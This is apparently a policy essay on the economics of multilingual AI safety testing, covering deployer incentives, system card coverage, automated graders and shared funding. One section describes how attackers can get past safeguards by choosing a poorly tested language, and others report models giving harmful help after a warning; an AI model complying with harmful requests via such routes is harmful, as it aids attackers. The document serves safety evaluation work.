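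When another company builds a service on a model, the developer has less control over how people use it and may bear less of the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much can depend on the deployer. In extended test conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds ahead of a user's messages) and in 99% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own consumer service. Anthropic attributes its improvements on Claude.ai largely to the system prompt, but some of the difference may come from the model's reasoning mode, which is always on in Claude.ai and was off for some of the runs without a system prompt.

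Anthropic encourages deployers to add comparable safeguards if children or malicious users may be present. A deployer that adds nothing may get a result close to the 86% figure. If a deployer writes its own instructions, for example in Swahili for a tutoring service, it creates a version of the product that Anthropic has not tested.

### Why deployers may not pay for enough safety

Accidents cost deployers customers, so they have some reason to pay the developer for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety this arrangement produces. The model has one developer, at least two competing deployers and the deployers' customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, while the developer bears none of it directly.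 The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data to add for its own service.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

*a + b ÷ (F + P^ρ)^β*

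*P* is the amount of data from the developer and *F* is the amount the deployer adds. The term *a* covers costs that more data cannot remove. *b* is the extra cost of accidents when there is little safety data, and *β* measures how quickly data reduces that extra cost. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data suits a particular service. If *ρ* is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 of the deployer's own.

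Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with sales. Each deployer has a target amount of safety data, beyond which another example costs more than it saves. The deployer makes up any shortfall in the developer's data. If its target is 1,000 examples and the developer's data is worth 400 of them, it adds 600.

The developer recovers its spending only through fees, which it negotiates after paying for the data. Each fee therefore depends on what the model is worth to the deployer, not on what the data cost. A developer with enough bargaining power to capture half of each deployer's gain still pays the full cost of its data. With a flat subscription fee and *ρ* at 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the companies' combined profit, as long as the deployers still add some of their own. The deployers would be better off jointly paying for more data, but each one negotiates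 alone.

Competition between deployers has the opposite effect. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When Tsoy adds rival developers and assumes that switching between them is costly, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. A larger market never reduces safety investment in the model and often increases it, which is consistent with the neglect of small languages.

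Tsoy also works out what a regulator could achieve, assuming perfect enforcement:

| Measure | Effect on safety data | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for deployers | The total rises to the standard if deployers would otherwise have done less, and the developer never does less than before | If the standard is too strict, deployers may stop using the model |
| Audited minimum for the developer | The developer does more and deployers do less, so the total rises only if the developer's part exceeds the deployers' own target | If the minimum is too strict, the developer may leave the market |
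| Higher fines for accidents | The total rises | Profits fall, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety data | The total rises if the money goes to deployers that are adding data, or to the developer if they are not | The regulator has to find the money |

An audit can reduce duplicated work without making customers safer. Suppose it raises the developer's contribution from 400 examples to 700. Each deployer with a target of 1,000 then adds 300 instead of 600, so its customers are as safe as before. The audit can still be worthwhile, because it saves ten deployers from each collecting another 300 similar examples. To make the customers safer, the regulator would have to push the developer's contribution above 1,000 or raise the deployers' target.

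If a regulator shifts existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and investment doesn't change. New liability raises investment if data can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost makes the business less profitable and may reduce spending on safety.

Tsoy's model covers training data and ordinary errors but excludes catastrophic risks. Applying it to evaluations is an inference, but evaluations and training data have similar economics. The developer pays once for a test of medical questions in Swahili, and the test helps every deployer that serves Swahili speakers. If deployers bear 20% of the harm and the developer captures half of what they save, preventing $500,000 of harm earns the developer $50,000. To recover its $202,500, the developer would need the test to prevent about $2 million of harm.

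The market probably works worse for tests than for data. In Tsoy's analysis, deployers know how safe the model is when they bargain, but real deployers often can't tell how safe a model is in an untested cell, so they have little basis for paying more for a safer one. A developer may also prefer not to know about a failure if a written record of it could help someone who sues.

### What developers report testing

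If developers follow the rule, they should test in languages with many users or high revenue, in subjects where mistakes do serious damage, and for groups they serve directly. Recent system cards mostly fit this prediction.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. xAI's older *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports thousands of harmful queries in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives one safety score "across multiple languages". OpenAI's Astra card gives no results by language in its chapters on model safety, robustness, health and factual errors.

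Anthropic and xAI list nine languages between them, all with tens of millions of speakers. Neither company lists Swahili or Bengali, even though Bengali has over 200 million speakers.

User numbers alone don't explain Anthropic's choice either. Anthropic tested in Korean but not in Spanish or Portuguese, which have far more speakers and are among the most common languages on ChatGPT after English. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and South Korea is a rich market. The seven languages also use six scripts, which suggests Anthropic wanted variety, one of the Forum's criteria.

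Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of the harmful requests without a system prompt, with a margin of 0.16 percentage points. A margin that narrow implies more than 10,000 graded answers. Anthropic could therefore probably publish a separate rate for each language, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, without running more tests. If each language had the same number of requests and six of the seven had a rate of 97.5%, the seventh could be below 90% and the overall rate would still be 96.34%.

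OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in how they treat young people. ChatGPT has teenage users, and OpenAI tests answers to under-18s in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Claude.ai accepts only adults, and the child safety failures and successes Anthropic describes mostly involve people who might exploit or abuse children, not children asking for advice. Anthropic's usage policy requires additional safeguards from companies that build services for minors on Claude. Each developer tests most closely what happens in its own product, as the rule would predict.

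Both companies test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The rule supports this even if few users raise the subject, because a single bad answer can lead to a death. OpenAI also tests health advice. Neither company breaks these results down by language, so readers can't tell from their cards whether a model that handles self-harm well in English also does so in Hindi.

OpenAI also directs tests towards heavily used cells by basing many of its test conversations on real ones that earlier models handled badly. Languages and subjects with many users are then more likely to appear in the tests, without anyone having to rank them. But a language with few users may hardly appear, however badly the model performs in it.

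Ability tests cover more languages than safety tests even for models built to do safety work. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models built to classify harmful content, but its 14-language test measures their general knowledge, not how well they recognise harmful content in those languages. One explanation is that ability attracts customers. Another is that when other people have already written a public test of general knowledge, *K* is little more than the price of running it, so the developer can profitably use it even in small markets.

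Running costs still give developers a reason to keep their standard tests short. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists 15 Gemini cards dated after Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But skipping the tests on a model would be risky. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models had.

Some developers may test in more languages than their system cards report, but unpublished results don't help deployers choose a model or decide which safeguards to add.

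### Misuse in languages that few people use

For ordinary users, it makes sense to rank languages by use, because twice as many users receive twice as many bad answers. This reasoning fails for misuse, because a malicious user can choose any language and needs only one in which the safeguards fail.

Suppose a developer cuts the failure rate on dangerous requests from 5% to 0.1% in 99 languages but leaves it at 5% in the hundredth. Someone who wants help with an attack and knows about the weak language is as likely to succeed as before. The risk from a determined attacker depends on the worst language, not the average, so testing a few more languages may add little protection while other weak ones remain. The extra testing still helps against people who try only their own language and give up.

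OpenAI already applies this worst-case reasoning to repeated attempts. In one of its robustness tests, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of tries, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time. A developer could apply the same rule to languages and pass a model only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that use is a poor guide here. It proposes covering more languages in adversarial testing than in other tests, because attacks "can exploit any language even where ordinary usage is limited". This would extend the floor well beyond the languages that matter commercially. The brief doesn't specify how many languages the floor should include or what failure rate it should allow, and these choices largely determine its cost.

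At $125 an item, the specialist price from the worked example, testing a minimum of 30 items in each of 100 languages would cost $375,000, which most developers could easily afford. But passing all 30 only rules out a failure rate above about 10%. If the safeguards failed 10% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of getting past them at least once. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 items per language, at a total cost of $37.5 million. The 30-item test would catch languages in which the safeguards have largely stopped working, but where they fail once in 50 attempts, it would find no failures more than half the time.

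Qualified testers would be harder to find than the money to pay them. According to Anthropic, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past Opus 5's cyber safeguards. The same effort in each of 100 languages would take roughly 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. The Forum wants native speakers to do such work, and they would also need to know cybersecurity.

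Some failed refusals are more dangerous than others. The Forum wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. A model may agree to help in a language it handles poorly and then give useless instructions. For now, this may make some small languages less risky than their refusal rates suggest. This protection will fade as models improve in those languages, so a developer would need to measure uplift again with each new model. The baseline for uplift also has to reflect the information available in the language of the test, and the Forum lists building these baselines among the work still to do.

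A developer that tests by risk therefore needs two rankings. For harm to ordinary users, it can rank cells by the number of people affected and the severity of mistakes. For misuse, it should rank languages by how useful the model's dangerous help is in each, however few people speak it. Testing for misuse costs more per user, and the developer's rule gives little reason to fund it, because the victims of an attack may never have been anyone's customers.

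## The case for automated testing, and how far it holds

Developers who prioritize tests by risk do so because human work is expensive. Supporters of automation would use much less of it. If language models can write test items, translate them and grade the answers, testing another group, such as Swahili-speaking teenagers, costs a few dollars, and a developer no longer has to decide whether that group is large enough to justify testing.

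Suppose a model can write, translate and check an item for five cents, and that an answer and its automated grade together cost one cent, as in the earlier worked example.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one cell of 300 items | $13,500 | $15 |
| Writing the grid of 1,600 cells | $21.6 million | $24,000 |
| Grading one answer to each item in the grid, for each model version | $7.2 million | $4,800, including the answers |

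These savings should grow, because native speakers' wages will not fall as fast as the cost of using AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the 13-fold rate, writing the whole grid a year from now would cost about $1,850.

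Automation also saves time. Marking the grid's answers in one week would take 1,200 human graders, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a grading model at once. And if models handle items about weapons or cyberattacks, fewer translators and annotators see details that could leak.

### The human work that models can replace

A developer with a good English test can use a model to translate it. In the worked example, this removes the $30 writing fee per item and leaves $15 for three reviewers, so a cell costs $4,500 instead of $13,500. The developer may also be able to drop the reviewers, depending on the language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a safety test with 45,000 entries in 12 languages, partly translated from English. When a language model translated in a single step, 71% of sampled Bengali items and 36% of Malay ones contained errors. The team then added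 a step to score each translation, including on whether it fitted the culture and kept the original harmful intent, and another to rewrite the poor ones. The error rates fell to 12% and 3%, and human annotators reviewed the results. Without that review, a 300-item Bengali cell would still contain about 36 faulty items.

A small translation error can turn a test item into a different question. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an English prompt about forging someone's handwriting. The Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy", and helping someone copy handwriting is not necessarily wrong. In another prompt, the translation changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model declined to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word.

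Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the English test, so it will never contain a local insult like "banana". Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, try to solve this with templates. A model turns each of 200 harmful English requests into a sentence with blanks, translates it, and fills the blanks with generic harmful terms, harmless terms, or real groups and events from the culture concerned. Other models check the results. This produces 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, which would have cost about $6.5 million at $30 each.

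Each language has about 3,600 prompts, but they are all variants of the same 200 requests, so they provide much less information than 3,600 independent prompts would. A model that passed 3,600 independent prompts would probably have a failure rate below 0.1%, while passing 200 would only rule out a rate above 1.5%. The true precision is somewhere between the two, because the variants do find extra failures. On a related set of prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing one version of each template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

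Only 9,463 of the prompts, about 4%, contain local content, which costs more to generate. This content is worth having because local and generic versions had fewer than half of their failures in common when the wording stayed the same. But it is hard for a model to check. Fluent speakers reviewed a sample in 11 languages, with one or two people for each, which left at least 49 of the 60 languages with no human check. The reviewers found the prompts natural and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model that refuses a supposedly harmless prompt may therefore be right.

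Automated graders save the most money over time, because grading recurs with every model version. For each version, grading one cell costs $3 with an automated grader, compared with $4,500 with three human graders.

A developer can also use fewer items. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how likely a model is to pass an item:

*P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

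*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *P* is the probability that the model passes the item. The item provides *a²P(1 − P)* of information about *θ*, which is highest when *P* is one half. With the same *a*, an item that a model passes half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it passes 99% of the time. A tester can keep the most informative items and estimate the full score from them.

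The savings are large for fixed benchmarks. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs describes a 14,000-question knowledge test that researchers cut to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford, 100 to 200 times less computation gave nearly the same ranking of models. Agent tests shrink much less, because each task is long and its result varies from run to run. Keeping only tasks that agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time reduced costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

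These methods are best at ranking models, which is often not the purpose of a safety test. They discard an item that almost every model passes because it does little to help rank them, but a tester needs 300 such items to show that failures are rarer than 1%. Choosing informative items also requires past results from many models, and there are no past results for an untested cell.

Finally, a developer can look for failures in live use. To protect privacy, a model removes personal details from the conversations and sorts them into topics, and staff see only totals. OpenAI already classifies requests automatically for its usage statistics. A similar system could count answers that look unsafe, without anyone having to write test items or guess what people ask.

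But live analysis finds a failure only after someone has received the bad answer. Privacy rules can also hide small cells. If the system reports only topics with at least 1,000 conversations, it will omit a cell with 200, even if half of the answers there are dangerous. The system also needs an automated grader to recognise bad answers, so it has that grader's weaknesses in each language.

### The joint testing exercise

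The most detailed public comparison of human and automated grades across languages comes from a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. Vij and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The institutes selected 699 prompts from three public datasets. Of these, 251 covered jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and 148 covered privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each.
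2. People and machine translation tools produced over 6,000 new prompts in nine languages besides English, and native speakers checked them. Some languages received only part of the set.
3. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B).
4. A third model graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
5. The institutes' own annotators graded the answers in their languages and recorded why they disagreed with the automated grades.

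*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that automated results at first looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A developer relying on the automated grades alone would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

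| Language | Share of answers on which human and automated grades differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of text available in a language does not predict these figures well. Japanese has plenty of text but came out worst, while Swahili was among the best. The Frontier Model Forum also describes the differences as material. But the figures may not all measure the same thing. The French institute reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and lower agreement on whether they were refusals, so disagreements about refusals probably account for much of the 8.3%.

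Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language in which the institutes tested it. The grader often failed to detect malicious intent, and it performed poorly when a prompt contained conflicting instructions or mixed languages. In English, privacy caused the most disagreement.

Disputes arose most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea.

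The Japanese institute published full counts for 400 answers from each model, covering the categories other than jailbreaking:

| Result | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the grader | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers that the grader accepted | 40 | 19 |

The grader never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all of its errors made the models look safer. For Model 2, its verdicts differed from people's on fewer than 5% of answers, yet it missed 63% of the unacceptable ones. Agreement can be high simply because most answers are acceptable. The grader ranked the two models correctly, which is enough for a buyer choosing between them, but its results would badly mislead a hospital that wanted to know how often either one fails.

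In other languages the grader erred in both directions. It marked some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Farsi refusals often explain before they decline, since a blunt refusal can seem impolite, and the grader missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. It also rejected a Farsi ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which the man had a Western name.

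Human grades are an imperfect standard too. Several languages had only one annotator. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds, and the automated grader's output occasionally helped them reconsider. The Japanese institute says that annotators could see the automated grades, which may have made them more likely to agree with those grades. If so, the real differences between human and automated grades were larger than those in the table.

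Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on a follow-up exercise that tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks per language. The automated grades were kept separate from the main annotation sheets. One automated grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller one on 23% to 41%. The rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but the automated graders sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

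The models and tasks differed between the two exercises, so the increase is only suggestive. Still, agents are plausibly harder to grade, because graders must follow a long series of actions. Translation was also harder, because agent tests include simulated software tools. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which caused the tool to fail.

### The same answer in different languages

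A cheaper way to test a grader is to give it the same answer in several languages and check whether the grade changes, which requires no human grades. This can only reveal inconsistency, so a grader that makes the same mistake in every language would pass.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared graders' verdicts in English with their verdicts in other languages. The graders were more consistent in European languages than in Arabic or Telugu, even when the grader was a model built for multilingual use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, gives the average kappa across 25 languages as about 0.3, where 1 means verdicts always match and 0 means they match only as often as they would by chance. Larger models did not reliably do better. Most of the tasks were general, such as translation and summarising, so the result may not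 carry over fully to safety.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, studied safety directly by giving six graders 356 answers in English and in Google translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Most of the answers offered advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people. The rest responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

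For violence and crime, four of the six graders judged safety fairly consistently across languages, scoring between 0.75 and 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The other two scored 0.37 and 0.50. For regulated advice and decisions, five graders scored between 0.09 and 0.58. The sixth, GPT-4o-Mini, which had also written the answers, gave them all the same safety verdict, so it had no meaningful score.

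Raw agreement can overstate how consistently a grader judges safety across languages. One grader's safety verdicts on regulated advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. If a grader calls 99% of answers safe in both English and Telugu, its verdicts will match about 98% of the time even if it picks the unsafe ones at random.

The graders also disagreed about the regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe on the grounds that a model should not be giving it, and the other graders did not. Better language skills won't settle this disagreement, because it is about the standard. The results for violence may also overstate the graders' ability, because most of those answers were refusals or standard disclaimers, which were probably easier to judge. An answer about how much painkiller a 15-year-old can take is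 closer to the regulated advice, where the graders did worse.

### What people still have to check

Researchers often skip human checks in the languages that need them most. Of the 33 papers in the survey, 23 compared the grader with human or reference grades in at least one language. But one of these used its grader in five languages and checked it against human grades only in English. Eight papers didn't check the grader at all, and three of those graded answers in low-resource languages. The survey recommends that people grade at least a small sample in each language.

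*IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared its automated grader with people on 100 answers per language. They agreed well on whether an answer was safe, with a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. A check of this size costs $1,500 per language if three people grade every answer and each is paid $5 per answer.

A sample of 100 answers is enough to detect a poor grader, but it may be too small to show how many failures the grader misses. If 3% of answers are unsafe, the sample will contain about three of them. If the grader accepts 10% of unsafe answers, a tester needs about 100 unsafe answers to estimate that share to within six percentage points. Finding that many at a 3% failure rate means grading about 3,300 answers, for $50,000. A weaker model that fails 20% of the time would produce that many in 500 answers, for $7,500.

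The cheaper method assumes that the grader misses the same share of failures whichever model it grades. If that share is *m*, and the grader never rejects a good answer, then

*true failure rate = measured failure rate ÷ (1 − m)*

In the Japanese data, the grader missed 49% of Model 1's bad answers. Correcting Model 2's measured rate of 2.8% for this miss rate gives 5.4%. That is closer to the human result of 7.5% but still too low, because the grader missed 63% of Model 2's bad answers. With so few bad answers, the difference between the two miss rates could be chance, but it could also mean that testers have to check the grader again for each new model.

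A tester can compensate for random misses by using more items. If a grader misses a share *m* of failures at random and finds none in *n* items, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *m*)). A grader that misses half of all failures needs 600 items to reach the same bound as a grader that misses none and tests 300, which adds little cost at a few cents an item. But if a grader accepts every harmful answer that begins with a warning, more items won't reveal those failures, and someone has to read the answers to notice the pattern.

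Suppose, then, that each language needs $7,500 of human grading to check the grader and $3,000 for three people to review a sample of 200 test items. The total cost of an automated test is

*L × $10,500 + C × 300 × $0.06*

where *L* is the number of languages and *C* the number of cells, and the six cents cover writing an item, answering it and grading the answer once.

| Scope | Written and graded by people | Automated, with human checks |
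|---|---|---|
| One language, 15 cells | $270,000 | $10,770 |
| 40 languages, 1,600 cells | $28.8 million | $448,800 |

Automation cuts the cost of the widest grid by about 98%. Adding a cell costs $18 in a language that people have already checked, but the first cell in a new language costs over $10,500. Almost all of the remaining money goes to people, so a 13-fold fall in model prices would cut the total for 40 languages by only 6%.

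This makes many languages worth testing that a developer would otherwise have had reason to skip, though the smallest still are not. Under the earlier assumptions about health questions, the number of weekly users at which a test is worth its cost to society falls from about 405,000 to about 21,000, and the number at which it is profitable for the developer falls from about two million to about 105,000.

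The fixed cost could be considerably higher, because the results on regulated advice suggest that a grader that works in one field may fail in another. Checking the grader separately in eight fields would raise the cost to $63,000 per language, or about $2.5 million for 40 languages. That is still less than a tenth of the cost of having people do everything. But the estimate excludes the cost of recruiting annotators, who are often scarcest in the languages where graders most need checking.

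### Whether newer graders remove the need

Supporters of automation can reply that the first joint exercise used a grader from early 2025 or before, chosen partly for its price, and that models have improved much since. Recent studies do report better agreement with human reviewers. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and human auditors on answers in South Asian languages. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which checked 3,840 answers in ten languages, the newer GPT-5 agreed with people on 93.4% of answers on average. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of answers, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83.

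These results make it likely that graders have improved, but they don't measure the improvement because the studies used different answers, languages and annotators. GPT-4o also had to choose between four labels, while the kappas for GPT-5.2 are for a choice between safe and unsafe, on which agreement tends to be higher. A fair test would have an old grader and a new one label the same answers and compare both with the same human annotators.

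The GPT-5.2 check covered 300 answers, 30 in each of ten languages. Agreement could average 95% across the languages even if it were only 70% in one. The average also doesn't show how many unsafe answers the grader accepted, which was the main problem in Japanese.

The choice of grader can still change the result. When *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, the measured failure rate of one tested model rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, although the two graders agreed on 94% of answers overall. If a developer had promised to keep failures below 8%, the model would pass under GPT-5.2 and fail under Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

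An automated grader doesn't need to agree perfectly with a person, because people also disagree with each other, as the native speakers in *BabelSafe* did. A grader that agrees with one speaker on 93% of answers may already do as well as a second speaker would, and it may be more consistent than a tired annotator. Price is a weak objection to using the best available grader. On one test in which agents reproduce research papers, Hugging Face puts grading at $66 a paper with a small model and about $830 with a larger one. At the rate Epoch estimates, the higher price would fall to the lower one in about a year.

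But testers have to check that even a perfect grader works in each language. If it catches all of 100 known unsafe answers in Yoruba, they can conclude that it probably misses fewer than 3% of such answers. Someone who speaks Yoruba has to identify those 100 answers, so the fixed cost per language remains.

Developers can spread that cost over time. Once people have graded a set of answers, a developer can test each new grader on the same set for a few dollars, provided the answers have not leaked into the grader's training data. The developer needs new human grades only when its models start to fail in new ways. Other developers could use the same set to check their own graders, although the company that paid for it has little reason to share it.

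## The case for shared funding

Once one developer has paid for a safety test, or for a set of human-graded answers, its competitors can use it too at almost no extra cost. Economists call something a public good if one party's use doesn't reduce the amount available to others and its owner can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. A published safety test meets both conditions, at least until its items leak. Supporters of shared funding argue that companies acting separately will build too few tests, because each can wait for another to pay.

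### Four developers and one test

In the worked example, a developer that bears 20% of the harm would gain $100,000 from a test in one language that costs $202,500, so it doesn't build the test. Suppose four developers have the same number of users in that language and would each gain $100,000.

| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
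| 1 | $202,500 | −$102,500 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $101,250 | −$1,250 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $67,500 | $32,500 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $50,625 | $49,375 | None left |

All four do well if they split the bill. But three developers still profit if the fourth drops out, and the fourth then gets the test for nothing, so each would like to be the one that drops out. Suppose they decide separately, and the project goes ahead only if at least three join. If each joins with probability *x*, joining is exactly as attractive as staying out when

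*3(1 − x) × $32,500 = x × $50,625*

The left side covers the cases in which the project needs a developer's signature to go ahead, and the right side covers those in which the other three would have paid anyway. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.66, which gives a 58% chance that at least three join. The test would therefore go unfunded 42% of the time, even though it is worth $400,000 to the developers, about twice its cost.

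A contract under which nobody pays unless all four sign would remove the temptation to drop out, since a developer that refused would get nothing. It works only if the other three would abandon the project even though it would still earn them $32,500 each without the fourth.

Real developers also gain unequal amounts. If the gains were $180,000, $150,000, $40,000 and $30,000, the total would still be $400,000, but two developers would lose money under an equal split of the cost. Charging each developer in proportion to its gain would solve this, but only the developer knows its gain, and it has an incentive to understate it. A company whose model does badly in the language may not want a common test at all, because buyers could then compare scores.

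Competitors that agree on joint spending also risk antitrust lawsuits, though US law can limit the damages. MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, regularly reports its membership to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026), such reporting limits antitrust plaintiffs to actual damages in specified circumstances. Plaintiffs can normally claim three times that amount.

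Even a perfect agreement among developers would leave some worthwhile tests unbuilt, because together they still count only 20% of the harm. A group of *N* similar developers profits from a test when

*N × σ × H > K*

where *H* is the harm that the test prevents among one developer's users. With four developers, *H* has to exceed about $253,000. A developer acting alone needs about $1 million, so cooperation helps a lot. But the test is worth its cost to society once *H* exceeds about $51,000, and the languages between $51,000 and $253,000 need money from someone who cares about the harm to users.

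Automation makes the problem smaller. An automated test with human checks costs $10,770, which any one of the four developers would pay for this language without help from the others. A developer would still skip a language in which the test earned it only $5,000, even though four developers could split the cost at about $2,700 each.

### Who pays, who chooses and who owns the results

| Arrangement | Who contributes | Who chooses the cells | Who owns the results |
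|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within ministers' priorities | The government, which may keep them secret |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The foundation and the groups it funds | Usually the grantee, often with a duty to publish |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | The members, by negotiation | The consortium |
| Levy scaled to use | Every developer above a set size | A public body | The public body |
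| Prize or purchase commitment | A government or foundation | The funder | Whoever the contract names |

Government institutes can have enough money for broad testing. According to DSIT, Britain's technology department, the UK's AI Security Institute had £66 million for 2025/26 and can expect £60 million a year until 2029/30. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. Writing the widest grid in the worked example would cost $21.6 million, more than a quarter of a £60 million (about $80 million) annual budget. The automated version with human checks would cost less than 1% of that budget.

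But the institute's main task is to test the most powerful models for security threats, and its grants follow the same priorities. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million and pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. One full grant, about $267,000, would pay for the 15-cell test in one language. However, the fund is meant for problems such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems, so a test of health advice in Swahili might not qualify.

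An institute also depends on its government's support. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had no statutory basis in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Institutes in different countries can split the work, as they did in the joint exercise that covered ten languages.

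Developers sometimes contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Similar credits for safety tests would pay for running models and for automated writing and grading, which are already the cheap parts of a multilingual test. Testers would still need money to pay human reviewers, such as Burmese speakers who check the test items.

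A levy would stop developers from waiting for each other, because none could opt out. A charge of one cent a year per weekly user would raise $12 million from ChatGPT alone, enough to pay for writing the widest grid in under two years. The US Food and Drug Administration already pays for much of its drug review with fees from drug companies.

It is difficult to choose what to charge for. Developers count users in different ways, and nobody can count the people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. A charge per user would also apply to free users in poor countries, who bring in little revenue. A charge of one cent per user would hardly matter, but a much larger one could give a developer a reason to withdraw from the places that most need tests. Charging a share of revenue would avoid this, and a public body could still spend the money where use is growing fastest.

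Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for finished work. Suppose a foundation offers a prize for the first good test in Burmese, and three equally capable teams consider entering. Each would spend $202,500 for a one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize would have to exceed $607,500 to attract all three. Two of the teams would receive nothing.

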